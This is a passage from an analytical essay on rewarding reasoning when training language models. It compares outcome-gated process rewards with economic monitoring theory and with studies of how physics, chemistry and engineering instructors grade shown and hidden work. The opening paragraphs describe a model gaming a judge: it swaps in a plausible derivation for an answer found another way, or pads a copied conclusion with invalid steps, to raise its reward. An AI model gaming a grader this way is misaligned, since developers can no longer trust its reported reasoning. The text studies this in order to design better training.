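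A model also gains by writing a justification for an answer it has already found. If it reaches £126 by D's method and then replaces the first line with 3 × 6 = 18, the judge sees the same text as script A. The reward rises from 0.6 to 1.0, although the answer is no more likely to be right. An additive reward would also rise by 0.4, so the gate does not reduce this incentive. The incentive is strongest when the model can be confident of the answer before it has a derivation, as in Tu and colleagues' problems, where the last part usually states the claim to be proved. They adopted a gate partly because a model could copy that claim as its conclusion and pad it with invalid steps. However, their judge also decides whether the proof is correct, so a proof that fools the judge also passes the gate.

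When several methods are available, the gate favours the more reliable one. Suppose a routine method works 90% of the time and has a process score of 0.6, while a more illuminating one works 65% of the time and has a process score of 1. The additive rewards are 0.78 for the routine method and 0.79 for the other, while the gated rewards are about 0.76 and 0.65. Anyone would want the more reliable method for pricing a floor, but it is less clearly desirable when a model is supposed to be learning methods that it can't yet carry out reliably.

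Finally, a model will tend to neglect the process on hard questions. The factor p in the derivative already implies this, and GRPO makes it worse in small groups. If only one of eight answers is right and the rest score 0, the right one gets an advantage of +2.65 whatever its process score, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. The process score makes a difference only when at least two answers are right. On a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, this happens in about 6% of groups of eight and about 84% of groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used. A developer can therefore recover much of the signal by using more computation to sample larger groups, but this doesn't help if no answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in such training, warns that a strict gate therefore gives no help at the start, when a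 model fails every attempt.

These predictions describe which behavior the reward favors. Training can reinforce only what the model sometimes writes, so a model that never invents steps won't start just because doing so would earn a higher reward.

### When to inspect someone's work

Economists have studied a similar choice for decades. An employer sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort, and can pay to inspect the work. The choice is whether to inspect after a good result or a bad one.

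*Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (Dye, 1986) found that in a variety of settings, an employer should inspect if and only if output falls below some cutoff. *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* extends this to employers who can choose how much to spend on each inspection, and finds that they should spend less as results improve. Examiners follow roughly this policy when they search the working behind a wrong answer. An outcome gate does the opposite, since it grades the reasoning only when the answer is right.

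But the answer depends on how the worker feels about risk. Baiman and Demski (1980), in *Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, identified cases in which each policy is best, and Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné (2002), in *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, generalized their theorem. An inspection makes pay depend on one more uncertain signal, and the employer has to compensate a risk-averse worker for that, so the employer should inspect when this compensation is lowest. Some workers mind an added risk much less when they are already well paid, so the employer should inspect them after good results. This is the best policy exactly when the worker's prudence, which measures how strongly aversion to an added risk depends on wealth, is more than three times the worker's risk aversion. If it is less, the employer should inspect after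 bad results.

If a worker values money by its square root, the two policies are equally good and only the frequency of inspection matters. If the worker values it by its logarithm, as economists commonly assume, the condition fails and the employer should inspect bad results.

The theorem assumes that inspections are costly, that the employer commits to a policy in advance, that the worker is risk-averse, and that the result and the inspection are independent signals for a given level of effort. A gate meets the first two assumptions. Running the judge takes money or computing time, which *HaPRL* saves by calling it only for right answers, and the code fixes the policy. The other two assumptions fit badly. An algorithm that raises average reward corresponds to a worker who is indifferent to risk, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to prefer one policy. A model's answer also usually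 depends on its working, so the signals aren't independent. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné note that with correlated signals it can be best to inspect both very good and very bad results.

The economic model closest to the gate is in Sinclair-Desgagné's *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (1999). A worker has one task with visible results and another that is harder to assess, and the employer assesses the second only after good results on the first. Working harder on the visible task makes an assessment more likely, and the worker benefits from an assessment only if they haven't neglected the other task. Effort on each task therefore makes effort on the other more worthwhile.

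The gated formula has this property because better process earns (1 − a)p, which grows with p. Under the additive formula, it earns 1 − a whatever the value of p. This follows from the arithmetic and needs no assumption about risk. Whether such a scheme is the best available is a separate question. Sinclair-Desgagné's *Incentives in Common Agency* (2001), which extends the idea to a worker with two employers, again requires prudence above three times risk aversion. The model also assumes that the result of each task depends only on the effort spent on it, whereas a right answer normally comes from sound reasoning.

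### Paying for one task and not another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding what is easy to measure can do harm. A worker who can shift effort freely between two tasks puts it where the next hour earns most. If the employer can measure only one task, paying for it draws effort away from the other. In their example, teachers paid by their students' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill basic skills. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract in their model is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

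This argument relies on assumptions that a gate doesn't meet, so it doesn't rule out rewarding answers, even though soundness is the hard-to-measure part of reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contracts are linear, meaning that they add up payments for each measure, while a gate multiplies two measures. Their worker also does some work willingly for a fixed wage, but a model in training learns nothing from a fixed reward because every answer gets the same score.

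Another of their results, more useful here, is that the case for rewarding the measurable task gets stronger when effort on one task makes the other easier. Rewarding right answers is therefore safest where sound reasoning is the easiest way to get them. Where guessing or a shortcut like D's is easier, a gate helps only to the extent that the judge can tell it from sound reasoning.

### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

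A developer might instead want to reward progress, to speed up learning without changing what the model should ultimately do. A carelessly designed progress reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

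Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show how to avoid this. The developer assigns a number, called a potential, to each stage of the work. The added reward for a step is the potential after it minus the potential before it. (If later rewards count for less, the developer discounts the potential after the step in the same way.) A cyclist that returns to the start gains nothing overall, because it loses on the way back what it earned on the way out. The best policy stays the same whatever potentials the developer chooses. No other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

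When later rewards aren't discounted, the potential must be zero once the work ends. Suppose that writing down the area of the floor raises the potential from 0 to 0.4. Scripts A and C both gain 0.4 for that step and lose it at the end, so their totals are the same as they would be without the extra reward. The intermediate rewards can still help an algorithm that learns from individual steps, but they make no difference to basic GRPO, which scores whole answers.

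A gated process score can give different totals to two right answers to the same question, so it is not a reward of this kind and can change the best policy. Suppose one method is always right but has a process score of 0.3, and another is right 80% of the time with a process score of 1. The first method scores higher if only the answer is rewarded, but with a gate at a = 0.6 it averages 0.72 and the second averages 0.80. A developer who uses a gate is accepting some wrong answers in exchange for better working, perhaps without noticing.

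*ProCredit* (2026), on training models to carry out multi-step tasks, keeps the final potential instead of setting it to zero. The total then includes a bonus for how far the model got, so failed attempts can differ in score. Every success still scores at least 1 more than every failure on the same task. If some policy can always succeed, the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those that always succeed. The proof depends on every success having made full progress, which gives all successes on a task the same score. It doesn't apply to a gate, which is meant to score some successes higher than others.

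## How graders treat shown and hidden reasoning

A reward formula uses a process score that a grader has to produce, often by deciding how to treat reasoning that isn't written down. Exam boards have rules for this. AQA gives a correct answer without working the benefit of the doubt, while a Scottish marker normally gives it no marks. University instructors mostly decide for themselves, and many give a higher score to a student who leaves the reasoning out than to one who writes it down and reveals a mistake.

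### Two solutions with the same answer

In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) interviewed 30 physics instructors, chosen at random from 107 in Minnesota who had recently taught an introductory course. Each instructor solved a problem, then graded five student solutions out of 10, as if grading a test in their own course.

In the problem, someone whirls an 18-newton stone on a string in a vertical circle with a radius of 65 centimetres, and lets go when the stone is moving straight up. The stone must rise to 23 metres above the lowest point of the circle. The task is to find the force the person must exert on the string as the stone passes that lowest point, and the answer is 1,292 newtons.

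Two of the five solutions reach this number in very different ways. In the first, the student draws a diagram, explains each step and makes two errors that cancel. The student calculates the speed at release as if the stone still had 23 metres to climb, although it is already 65 centimetres up, and gets a speed that is slightly too high. The student then assumes that the stone has the same speed at the bottom of the circle, where it actually moves faster, and so happens to get exactly the right speed for the bottom.

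The second solution is three unexplained lines of equations, which also appear in the first solution with at most trivial changes. The student never says where in the circle the stone has the speed v. If v is the speed at the bottom, the physics is right, but the student may have made the same two errors as the first student.

Twelve instructors scored the explained solution higher, thirteen scored the unexplained one higher, and five scored them equally. The researchers had marked the errors with boxed comments, so the instructors who scored the explained solution higher hadn't simply missed its mistakes. Scores varied more between individuals than between types of college.

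### The burden of proof

Henderson and colleagues then analysed the interviews with the six instructors from a research university, and found three themes in how the instructors justified their scores. The instructors wanted to see reasoning so they could tell whether a student understood. They were reluctant to deduct points from work that might be correct, but felt obliged to deduct them for a clear error. They also tended to read correct thinking into a solution that didn't spell it out. One instructor gave the unexplained solution full marks because "there's nothing in here that's wrong". Another assumed the student "had in mind exactly what I had in mind".

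Four of the six instructors expressed all three themes, which conflict when a student gives a right answer without reasons. Henderson and colleagues describe instructors as resolving this conflict by choosing who bears the burden of proof. Students who bear it earn points only for correct reasoning that the grader can see, while instructors who bear it deduct points only when they find evidence of a mistake. Five of the six put the burden on themselves.

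| Instructor | Explained solution | Unexplained solution | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | Student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | Instructor |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | Instructor |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | Instructor |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | Instructor |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Instructor |

Whether an instructor accepts the burden of proof doesn't determine which solution they prefer. Instructor 4 accepted it but still scored the explained solution three points higher. Instructors 3, 4 and 6 took points off the unexplained solution because they required students to show their reasoning, even though they believed its author understood the physics.

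A penalty of this kind can easily be too small to encourage students to explain their answers. Instructor 3 took 0.8 points off the unexplained solution and 3.2 off the explained one. Suppose this instructor would give 10 to a flawless explanation. A student who has the right answer then gains 0.8 points by explaining it flawlessly, but loses 2.4 if the explanation reveals errors like these. Explaining raises the student's expected score only if the chance of such errors is below 25%. It never raises the score with instructor 5, who already gives 10 to a right answer without reasons, but it always does with instructor 1.

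This applies only when the answer is right, because the working on a wrong answer is the student's best chance of partial credit. So under these graders, a student who is sure of the answer but unsure of the method does best to write little. This is unfortunate, because that student would benefit most from having someone check the method.

Almost all of the 30 instructors reported telling students to show their reasoning. Henderson and colleagues expect students to trust the scores over the instructions, and to conclude, after comparing papers with classmates, that explaining their reasoning is dangerous. They inferred this from the instructors' scores and didn't measure what students did.

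### Teaching assistants

At large American universities, graduate teaching assistants do much of the grading. For *Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches* (Marshman, Maries and colleagues, 2020), 43 new assistants graded the same two solutions, both as quiz answers and as homework. They were asked to imagine that they ran the course and that their students knew how they graded. Eighteen of the assistants graded the solutions again after a semester of teaching and a training course. *Instructional Goals and Grading Practices of Graduate Students after One Semester* (Henderson, Marshman and colleagues, 2015) compares those 18 with the original 30 instructors.

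| Graders | Preferred explained | Preferred unexplained | Equal | Mean, explained | Mean, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 instructors, test | 12 | 13 | 5 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| 43 assistants, quiz | 10 | 28 | 5 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| 43 assistants, homework | 15 | 25 | 3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 18 assistants, quiz, after a semester | 6 | 11 | 1 | 6.6 | 8.3 |

The assistants preferred the unexplained solution more often than the instructors did, mainly because they graded the visible errors more harshly. The two groups gave the unexplained solution nearly the same average score.

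Seventeen assistants objected that the unexplained solution didn't show enough understanding for homework, compared with nine for the quiz. Six excused the lack of explanation in the quiz because students are short of time. One assistant wrote that the student who gave no explanation might have made the same mistake as the one in the explained solution, but still gave that student 10 out of 10 for the quiz and 9 for homework.

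Many of the assistants started from full marks and took points off for what they disliked, so a good explanation couldn't earn anything. About 30% counted the missing explanation against the unexplained solution, but only about 10% counted the written explanation in the explained solution's favour. More than 80% graded the explained solution on its physics, where the errors were visible, compared with about 30% for the unexplained one. Yerushalmi, Marshman and colleagues describe the same pattern in *Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students at the Beginning*, and add that many assistants noticed features such as a diagram or a stated principle but gave them no weight in the score.

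This wasn't because the assistants thought grades were only for ranking students. Of the 43, 93% had said that grading should help students learn.

The semester of teaching and training barely changed the overall pattern, but some graders changed their scores a lot. Ten of the 18 graders gave reasons for their final scores. Four ended up preferring the unexplained solution, and their average score for it rose from 6.5 to 9.8. They had come to think that a student in a quiz has no time to write more. The other six scored the explained solution at least as high as the unexplained one, and their average for the unexplained one fell from 6.8 to 5.3. One of them had at first loved the unexplained solution's brevity but now found it too hard to follow. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the training from that of the teaching.

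Teaching assistants ask for more reasoning when they find the subject hard themselves. In *Graduate teaching assistants use different criteria when grading introductory physics*, Henderson, Marshman and colleagues (2017) had 15 assistants grade solutions to the stone problem and a quantum mechanics problem. Each problem had an explained and an unexplained solution, both of which reached the right answer. In quantum mechanics, the explained solution averaged 8.47 and the unexplained one 6.57, a gap of 1.90 points (p = 0.008). On the stone problem, the gap was only 0.86 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.274). One assistant said that "since I can do it in my mind", introductory students could too.

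That reasoning seems backwards, since the stone problem is hard for the students who have to solve it. Part of the larger gap may come from the solutions themselves, though, because the explained stone solution contains the two errors and the paper mentions none in the explained quantum solution. Unlike the 43, these 15 assistants also scored the explained stone solution higher on average, which shows how much small groups of graders can differ.

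### Chemistry instructors

The preference for unexplained work may be weaker in chemistry. In *Comparing Chemistry Faculty Beliefs about Student Problem-Solving with Grading Practices* (Mutambuki, 2010), ten chemistry instructors thought aloud while grading five solutions, and their scores matched their stated beliefs to varying degrees. In *Science Faculty Grading Practices on Quantitative Problems* (Barney and Macinta, 2012), six of ten chemistry instructors and three of seven earth science instructors put the burden of proof on the student, compared with one of the six physicists.

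Barney and Macinta also combined their results with those of the 30 physicists. Of the 47 instructors, 49% graded in a way that would encourage students to show reasoning, and 34% graded in a way that could seem to penalize it. Thirteen of the physicists are in the second group, so only about three of the 17 other instructors are. The researchers suspect that chemistry problems themselves explain some of the difference. The samples are too small to conclude much more.

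Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) studied how instructors grade written answers to conceptual chemistry questions. Twenty-nine instructors, 22 of them graduate students, graded up to 12 real exam answers that the researchers had chosen because they seemed partly correct. Some instructors credited only what the student had written, while others inferred what the student must have understood. Among experienced instructors, those who inferred understanding gave scores about 11 percentage points higher. First-year graduate instructors graded more generously overall than experienced ones, but their scores did not differ significantly by whether they inferred understanding.

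Both kinds of grader defended their approach as fair. Literal graders treat everyone alike by ignoring what they only suspect, while graders who infer are trying not to punish students for clumsy writing. Appealing to fairness therefore doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof.

### Agreement between graders

Three of the 12 chemistry answers received scores ranging from 0 to 100%. Some instructors graded more harshly than others overall, but this accounted for only 12.8% of the variation in scores. The rest came from differences between the answers and disagreements about particular ones. One student made a correct statement and then contradicted it. An instructor who read the answer as a whole gave it 0 out of 6, while another, who awarded points idea by idea, gave it 3.

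Adjusting for harsh and lenient graders would do little to resolve a disagreement like that. The graders would have to agree beforehand on whether a contradiction cancels a correct statement, as Pearson Edexcel's examiners do when a student writes two methods. In Herridge and colleagues' study, only nine of the 29 instructors consistently wrote a rubric before grading, although their department used shared rubrics for its real exams.

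Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2018), in *The challenges of changing teaching assistants’ grading practices*, tested whether a detailed rubric would help. Fifteen assistants, apparently the same ones who graded the quantum problem, first graded the two stone solutions without a rubric. After a class discussion they graded them again with one, discussed the rubric further, and graded them without it at the end of the semester. The rubric gave 2 points out of 10 for describing the problem, 2.5 for stating and justifying the relevant principles, 3 for applying them, 1 for the mathematics and 1.5 for a reasonable final answer, with a small bonus for checking it. Four of the researchers used the rubric to set an expert score.

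| | Mean, explained | Spread | Mean, unexplained | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rubric | 7.93 | 1.24 | 7.07 | 2.71 |
| With the rubric | 7.98 | 0.70 | 6.07 | 1.68 |
| Experts with the rubric | 6.50 | – | 4.00 | – |
| End of semester, no rubric | 8.16 | 1.60 | 7.65 | 3.10 |

The spread (standard deviation) of the assistants' scores fell by roughly 40% for both solutions while the assistants used the rubric, but by the end of the semester it was higher than at the start. The rubric seems to have helped while it was in use without changing what the assistants valued, though the class discussion may also have contributed to the temporary improvement.

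Closer agreement didn't make the scores accurate. With the rubric, the assistants agreed best on the explained solution, but their average was about 1.5 points above the experts' score, more than twice the spread of the assistants' scores. For the unexplained solution, their average was about 2 points too high. Most of the assistants filled in that solution's missing reasoning themselves and gave it credit for stating and justifying principles, although its author had done neither. Checking only whether graders agree can therefore miss an error they share.

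Even the 4 points that the experts gave the unexplained solution came entirely from equations and an answer that looked right. The experts also gave this solution the point for mathematics, which they withheld from the explained solution because of its visible errors. So a rubric that rewards explanation can still penalize students for mistakes that only an explanation reveals.

When asked about the rubric's drawbacks, 53% of the assistants said that it was inflexible or made them take points off a right answer. One assistant gave full marks to a student with a right answer in a quiz, and was sure that the student "did the right thing".

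### When a good result improves the grade for the process

That assistant was judging the process by its result. Psychologists call this outcome bias when the result carries no extra information about how good the process was. In five studies reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to undergraduates and told them the outcomes. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information that the decision maker had.

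In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people, compared with 20 in the original, and found the effect again. It may not extend to every kind of judgment, since *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect people's judgments of how ethical a decision was.

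Grading mathematics differs from judging a gamble because a right answer is evidence of sound working. Suppose a grader thinks an unclear step is as likely to be sound as not, and that sound working reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound working 30%. A right answer then raises the chance that the step is sound from 50% to 75%, so it isn't irrational for the grader to be more generous.

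An outcome gate has already rewarded the right answer, so a judge who reasons this way rewards it a second time. Nearly all of the extra credit goes to unclear work, because clearly sound work already scores close to the maximum. In the example, if the judge scores each response by how likely it is to be sound, the gap between a clear solution and an unclear one shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. GRPO would cancel a bonus that every answer in a group received equally, but it can't restore a distinction that the judge has reduced.

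If a judge sees only right answers, the developer also has no way to notice the problem. The developer could see the bias if the same judge graded some wrong answers with equally good working and scored them lower.

The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from the judge, but this is difficult. A judge who knows about the gate can infer that every answer submitted for grading is right, so the developer would have to mix in wrong ones and lose the saving from grading only successes. The working also often reveals the answer. In script A, the last line of working is 18 × 7 = 126, and a judge without that line couldn't check the multiplication. Hiding the outcome also discards useful evidence, because a careful judge who knows an answer is wrong will look for a mistake.

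Hiding the final answer from the grader also wouldn't change who bears the burden of proof. The instructor who found nothing wrong in the unexplained solution was also reacting to the absence of visible errors, and would have found none with the answer hidden. A developer who wants the burden to fall on the model has to tell the judge to give no credit for unwritten steps, and then check that it gives none. Most of the 15 assistants gave points for stating and justifying principles to a student who had written only equations, even though their rubric listed those items separately.

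## What students do when working earns marks

If graders give points for equations that look right, students can earn points by learning which equations to write down. *A Multi-Instructor Study of Assessment Techniques in Engineering Mechanics Courses* (Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald, 2019) describes engineering students at Michigan State University who memorize problems from homework, lectures and old exams. In the exam, they match each question to the memorized problem it most resembles and copy out that solution, adjusting it to look more relevant. Averill and colleagues call this studying to "maximize partial credit". They think it is often enough to pass, because a grader looking for a "correct approach" can't easily tell a remembered solution from an understood one.

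Suppose an exam gives seven points out of ten for method and three for the answer. A student who writes enough correct steps to earn six points on every question gets 60% without solving any problems.

Averill and colleagues conclude that most students study this way, but their evidence is informal classroom experiments and hundreds of informal conversations with students, and they give no figures. Other instructors have the same complaint. In *Effect of Mastery-graded Exams on Student Outcomes in Statics and Mechanics*, Ritz, Dimiduk and van Paridon (2020) describe a problem about a twisted shaft, where balancing the forces doesn't provide enough equations. A student can earn substantial credit without noticing this, by writing some equations for balance and some for the angle of twist. According to *Mastery-Based Testing in Undergraduate* (2019), teachers often feel they have to give some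 credit to a student who writes anything relevant. The strategy would therefore probably work, but it is unclear how common it is.

### Strict grading at Michigan State

Between 2016 and 2018, Averill and colleagues tried a stricter scheme in a second-year course on the mechanics of materials. A correct answer with a complete supporting solution earned 100%. A wrong answer earned 80% if it resulted only from one or two minor errors, such as a slip in algebra or a misread number. An answer with any conceptual error earned 0.

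In the first round, graders gave credit only for correct solutions. Students then had to find their own mistakes and appeal in writing for the 80%. For the tiling question, script C would get 0 at first and 80% once the student noticed that 18 × 7 isn't 116. Script D, which adds the sides of the floor, would get 0 despite its right answer, if the grader read the working.

That proviso matters if a computer grades the work. Ardister, Recktenwald and Roccabianca (2024), in *Paper or Silicon*, tried this with about 15 students in a later version of the course. The computer checked only answers and allowed several attempts, so it would give 100% to a student whose errors cancelled and 80% to one who found the answer by trial and error. The paper rubric gives both 0, although Ardister and colleagues concede that a human grader might also miss cancelling errors.

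The new course changed much more than the rubric. Students had two or three attempts at each midterm exam and kept their best score on each section. There were four or five midterms instead of two, and nobody graded the homework. The instructors also taught a step-by-step procedure for each type of problem.

All students took the same final exam, with no retakes. The new sections averaged about 15 to 30 points out of 100 higher than the ordinary ones. The instructor of the ordinary sections then adopted the new scheme, and their next class averaged 19 to 25 points higher than the earlier two. A difference in teaching ability is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores.

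However, Averill and colleagues graded everyone's final exam with the strict rubric. Students in the ordinary sections had spent the semester earning points for unfinished solutions, while the others had practised finishing and checking theirs. Some of the gap may reflect that practice rather than a better understanding of mechanics.

### The attempt to repeat it at Cornell

Ritz and colleagues adapted the scheme for a Cornell course that combined statics, the study of forces on objects at rest, with the mechanics of solids. They compared 93 students under strict grading with 114 under ordinary partial credit. The two groups had almost the same average grades beforehand. Everyone took the same final exam, which the researchers scored both ways.

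| Scoring of the final exam | Strict section | Ordinary section | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 67.5 | 63.9 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| Strict rubric | 51.5 | 46.0 | 5.5 | 0.051 |

Neither gap is statistically significant, and the sections improved by similar amounts on a separate test of concepts. But this doesn't show that strict grading had no effect. The 5.5-point gap, with a p-value so close to 0.05, is compatible with a true difference of about 0 to 11 points, so the benefit could be useful, though not as large as Michigan State's. An experienced instructor taught the strict section and a novice taught the other, so even the small gap may not come from the grading.

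Ritz and colleagues think the main reason for the weaker result is that Cornell had fewer exams. Michigan State students took ten or more over the semester, starting in the second or third week. Cornell students had two midterms, the first in week six, with all three versions of each given within eight days. This left Cornell students much less time to discover that their usual way of studying didn't work and to try another. The retakes also covered only the longer problems, because they had to fit into a 50-minute class.

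The double scoring at Cornell also gives a rough test of the original complaint. Switching from the strict rubric to partial credit raised the average by 16.0 points in the strict section and 17.9 in the ordinary one. If a semester of ordinary grading had made students much better at collecting partial credit, the ordinary section should have gained much more than the strict one. Perhaps both groups had already learned the strategy in earlier courses, or most partial credit goes to students who understand part of the problem.

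### Withholding partial credit without offering retakes

*Mastery Learning in an Introductory Materials Engineering Course* (Breid, 2026) defines mastery learning as requiring students to show thorough understanding and letting them retest what they haven't yet mastered. A comparison between such a course and an ordinary one can't separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of the retests.

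An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of grading. In *A study of the effects of different scoring plans on student performance*, Pawliczek (1975) taught two sections of an elementary accounting course the same way but had their tests scored differently. One section, of 35 students, got credit for each correct part of a transaction, while the other, of 28, got credit only if the whole transaction was correct. A student with two of three lines right scored 67% in the first section and 0 in the second. Neither section had retakes. Pawliczek favoured the strict scheme, so he gave it to the section that had done worse on an aptitude test, to make a result in its favour harder to get.

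After six weeks, both sections took the same four-part test.

| Part of the test, scored strictly | Maximum | Partial-credit section | Strict section |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 7 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| II | 16 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| III | 10 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| IV | 25 | 14.9 | 16.3 |

The differences on the first three parts were statistically significant. The strict section also did better when Pawliczek rescored the test with partial credit, scoring 60.5 out of 75 against 56.5, but that difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. On part II he counted "impossible answers", which no real transaction could produce, such as a change to only one side of an equation. The strict section averaged 5.5 of these and the other section 7.7.

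Before this test, 75% of the strict section had come to Pawliczek's office for help at least once, compared with 34% of the other section. He suspected that partial credit had led many students to think they were doing well enough. That explanation is more about information than incentives, since a student who sees 67% may stop studying even though more study would still earn more marks. Pawliczek accepted that partial credit with a higher pass mark might work just as well.

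He then graded nearly everyone strictly. The section that had started with partial credit caught up by the fourth test, and the two sections did about equally well on the final exam. This suggests the early harm, if the grading caused it, was reversible.

The main weakness is that Pawliczek taught both sections himself and expected one scheme to do better. He tried to treat them alike but acknowledged that he couldn't rule out having conveyed his expectations. With only two sections, any other difference between the classes could also have affected the result. The experiment is decent evidence that strict grading can help without retakes, but it is one experiment from half a century ago. The strict grading also applied to small units, so a student who got one transaction wrong lost credit for that transaction rather than for a page of work.

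### Paying students to correct their mistakes

Letting students correct their mistakes for marks can help even when they also get partial credit. In *Improving performance in quantum mechanics with explicit incentives to correct mistakes*, Brown, Mason and Singh (2016) compared four classes of the same university course. In two of them, 31 students could recover up to half the points they had lost on each midterm problem by submitting a corrected solution, while the 33 students in the other two classes could not. Everyone received feedback and the official solutions, but the first group received the solutions only after submitting corrections.

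The two groups had nearly identical midterm scores. On the final exam, which repeated four midterm problems word for word, the students who had been offered marks for correcting their work did significantly better (p = 0.002). Students who had done badly on the midterm benefited most. The repeated problems tested whether students had learned from particular mistakes, and they might not have done as well on new problems.

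This scheme gives points for working on a problem the student got wrong, so it is a form of partial credit. Unlike ordinary partial credit, which rewards the correct parts of a failed attempt, it requires the student to repair the solution. The appeals at Michigan State have a similar purpose. Ritz and colleagues thought that making students find their own errors was worth keeping, but that partial credit should be more generous where there are no retakes.

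*Adapted Mastery Grading for Statics* (Craugh, 2017) describes a course at the United States Naval Academy that combined strict grading with retakes. A correct solution earned 100% on the first attempt, 85% on the second and 70% on the third, with slightly less for a minor error. Anything worse earned 0 and a retake with an easier problem. Students who wrote essentially nothing on the first attempt lost 15%, which gave them a reason to write something even if they had no method.

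The 47 students in this retake scheme and 180 others took the same final exam, which gave ordinary partial credit. The two groups had similar scores overall. Among students with weaker previous grades, those in the scheme did better than those outside it, but this advantage disappeared at a previous average of about 3.6 out of 4. Craugh bases this on two fitted lines and doesn't test whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

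Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect such a pattern. Suppose a student has the same chance of solving a problem correctly on each attempt, and stops after succeeding. With one attempt and no partial credit, raising that chance by 10 percentage points always adds 10 points to the expected score. Under Craugh's scale, raising it from 10% to 20% adds about 19 points, but raising it from 80% to 90% adds only about 2. Retakes therefore shift the reward for studying towards students who are likely to fail the first time.

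| Study | Restricted partial credit? | Second chance? | Result for the students in the new scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averill and colleagues | Yes | Retakes and appeals | 15 to 30 points higher |
| Ritz and colleagues | Yes | Partial retakes and appeals | No significant difference |
| Craugh | Yes | Retakes | Similar overall, weaker students higher |
| Pawliczek | Yes | No | Higher on all four parts, significantly on three |
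| Brown and colleagues | No | Corrections | Higher on repeated problems |

An experiment would need four groups to separate the two effects, one for each combination of with or without partial credit and with or without retakes. None of these studies has all four. More frequent exams may also account for some of Michigan State's large gain, since students practise whenever they take one. *Frequent mastery testing with second-chance exams leads to enhanced student learning* reports a benefit in another engineering course, but it too changed test frequency and second chances together.

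These five comparisons also stop at the end of the course, so they can't show whether students still knew the material a year later. In *Comparison of partial credit and mastery assessment on student learning and retention*, Sangelkar, Lasher and colleagues (2017) studied both learning and retention.

### Partial credit as a measure of knowledge

A student who nearly solves a problem usually knows more than one who can't start it, but strict grading gives both 0. This matters most when an exam has only a few long problems, because a single slip can decide the grade.

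Students can also earn partial credit through a second attempt, without a grader reading their working. In an exam described in *Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique* (2013), students kept choosing answers to each multiple-choice question until they found the right one, earning less for later attempts. As many as 10 of the 49 students would have failed without the partial credit, although it added less than 8 percentage points to each of their scores. It also helped distinguish stronger students from weaker ones, so it rewarded more than persistence.

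In *A comparison of integrated testlet and constructed-response question formats*, Slepkov and Shiell (2014) compared multiple-choice questions that allow repeated attempts with written physics problems. Each multiple-choice question had five options, and a correct answer earned 100% on the first attempt, 50% on the second and 10% on the third, so guessing would score 32% on average. The written problems were slightly better at separating strong students from weak ones, but pairs of graders disagreed enough about partial credit to raise serious doubts about its reliability. Swanson, Bingham and colleagues (2025), in *Mastery-Based Testing in Linear Algebra*, also call partial credit highly subjective. Students' working seems to contain useful information, but graders extract it inconsistently.

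Michigan State avoided some of this problem by changing the questions. Each exam had sections of concept questions, simple problems, average problems and one challenge problem. A student who could do only the first steps of a hard problem could still earn marks for them by fully answering easier questions. This seems better than making a grader guess what an unfinished answer means, though it doesn't test whether the student knows when to use each step.

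A marking scheme can also give less than proportional credit for partial knowledge. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes part of Vietnam's national exam in which each question has four true-or-false statements. One correct judgment earns 0.10 points, two earn 0.25, three earn 0.50 and all four earn 1. The fourth correct judgment therefore adds as much as the first three together. A student who guesses on all four statements gets about 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.50 if each correct judgment earned 0.25.

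The drawback is that students who know the same amount can get different scores. A student who makes six correct judgments across two questions earns 1.25 points if four are on one question and two on the other, but only 1.00 if three are on each. Nguyen and colleagues found that such differences can matter when many candidates have similar scores. On the 2025 history exam, one language model scored 0.042 points lower than it would have with proportional credit, which moved it from the 90th to the 77th percentile of human candidates.

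### Effort and stress under strict grading

According to the incentive calculation, rewarding the process only after success rewards better work least where success is unlikely. Students with little hope of a complete solution should then have less reason to improve part of one. Elby's preliminary interviews about Michigan State's scheme, in *Collaborative Research*, partly fit this prediction. Students who could keep up with their work tended to feel less anxious and to study more for understanding. Those who were working several jobs or struggling in other courses mostly didn't change how they studied. But Elby explains that they had no time for the appeals and retakes, which is different from having no incentive. Craugh's weaker students apparently benefited from a course that scheduled retakes in a free period straight after class.

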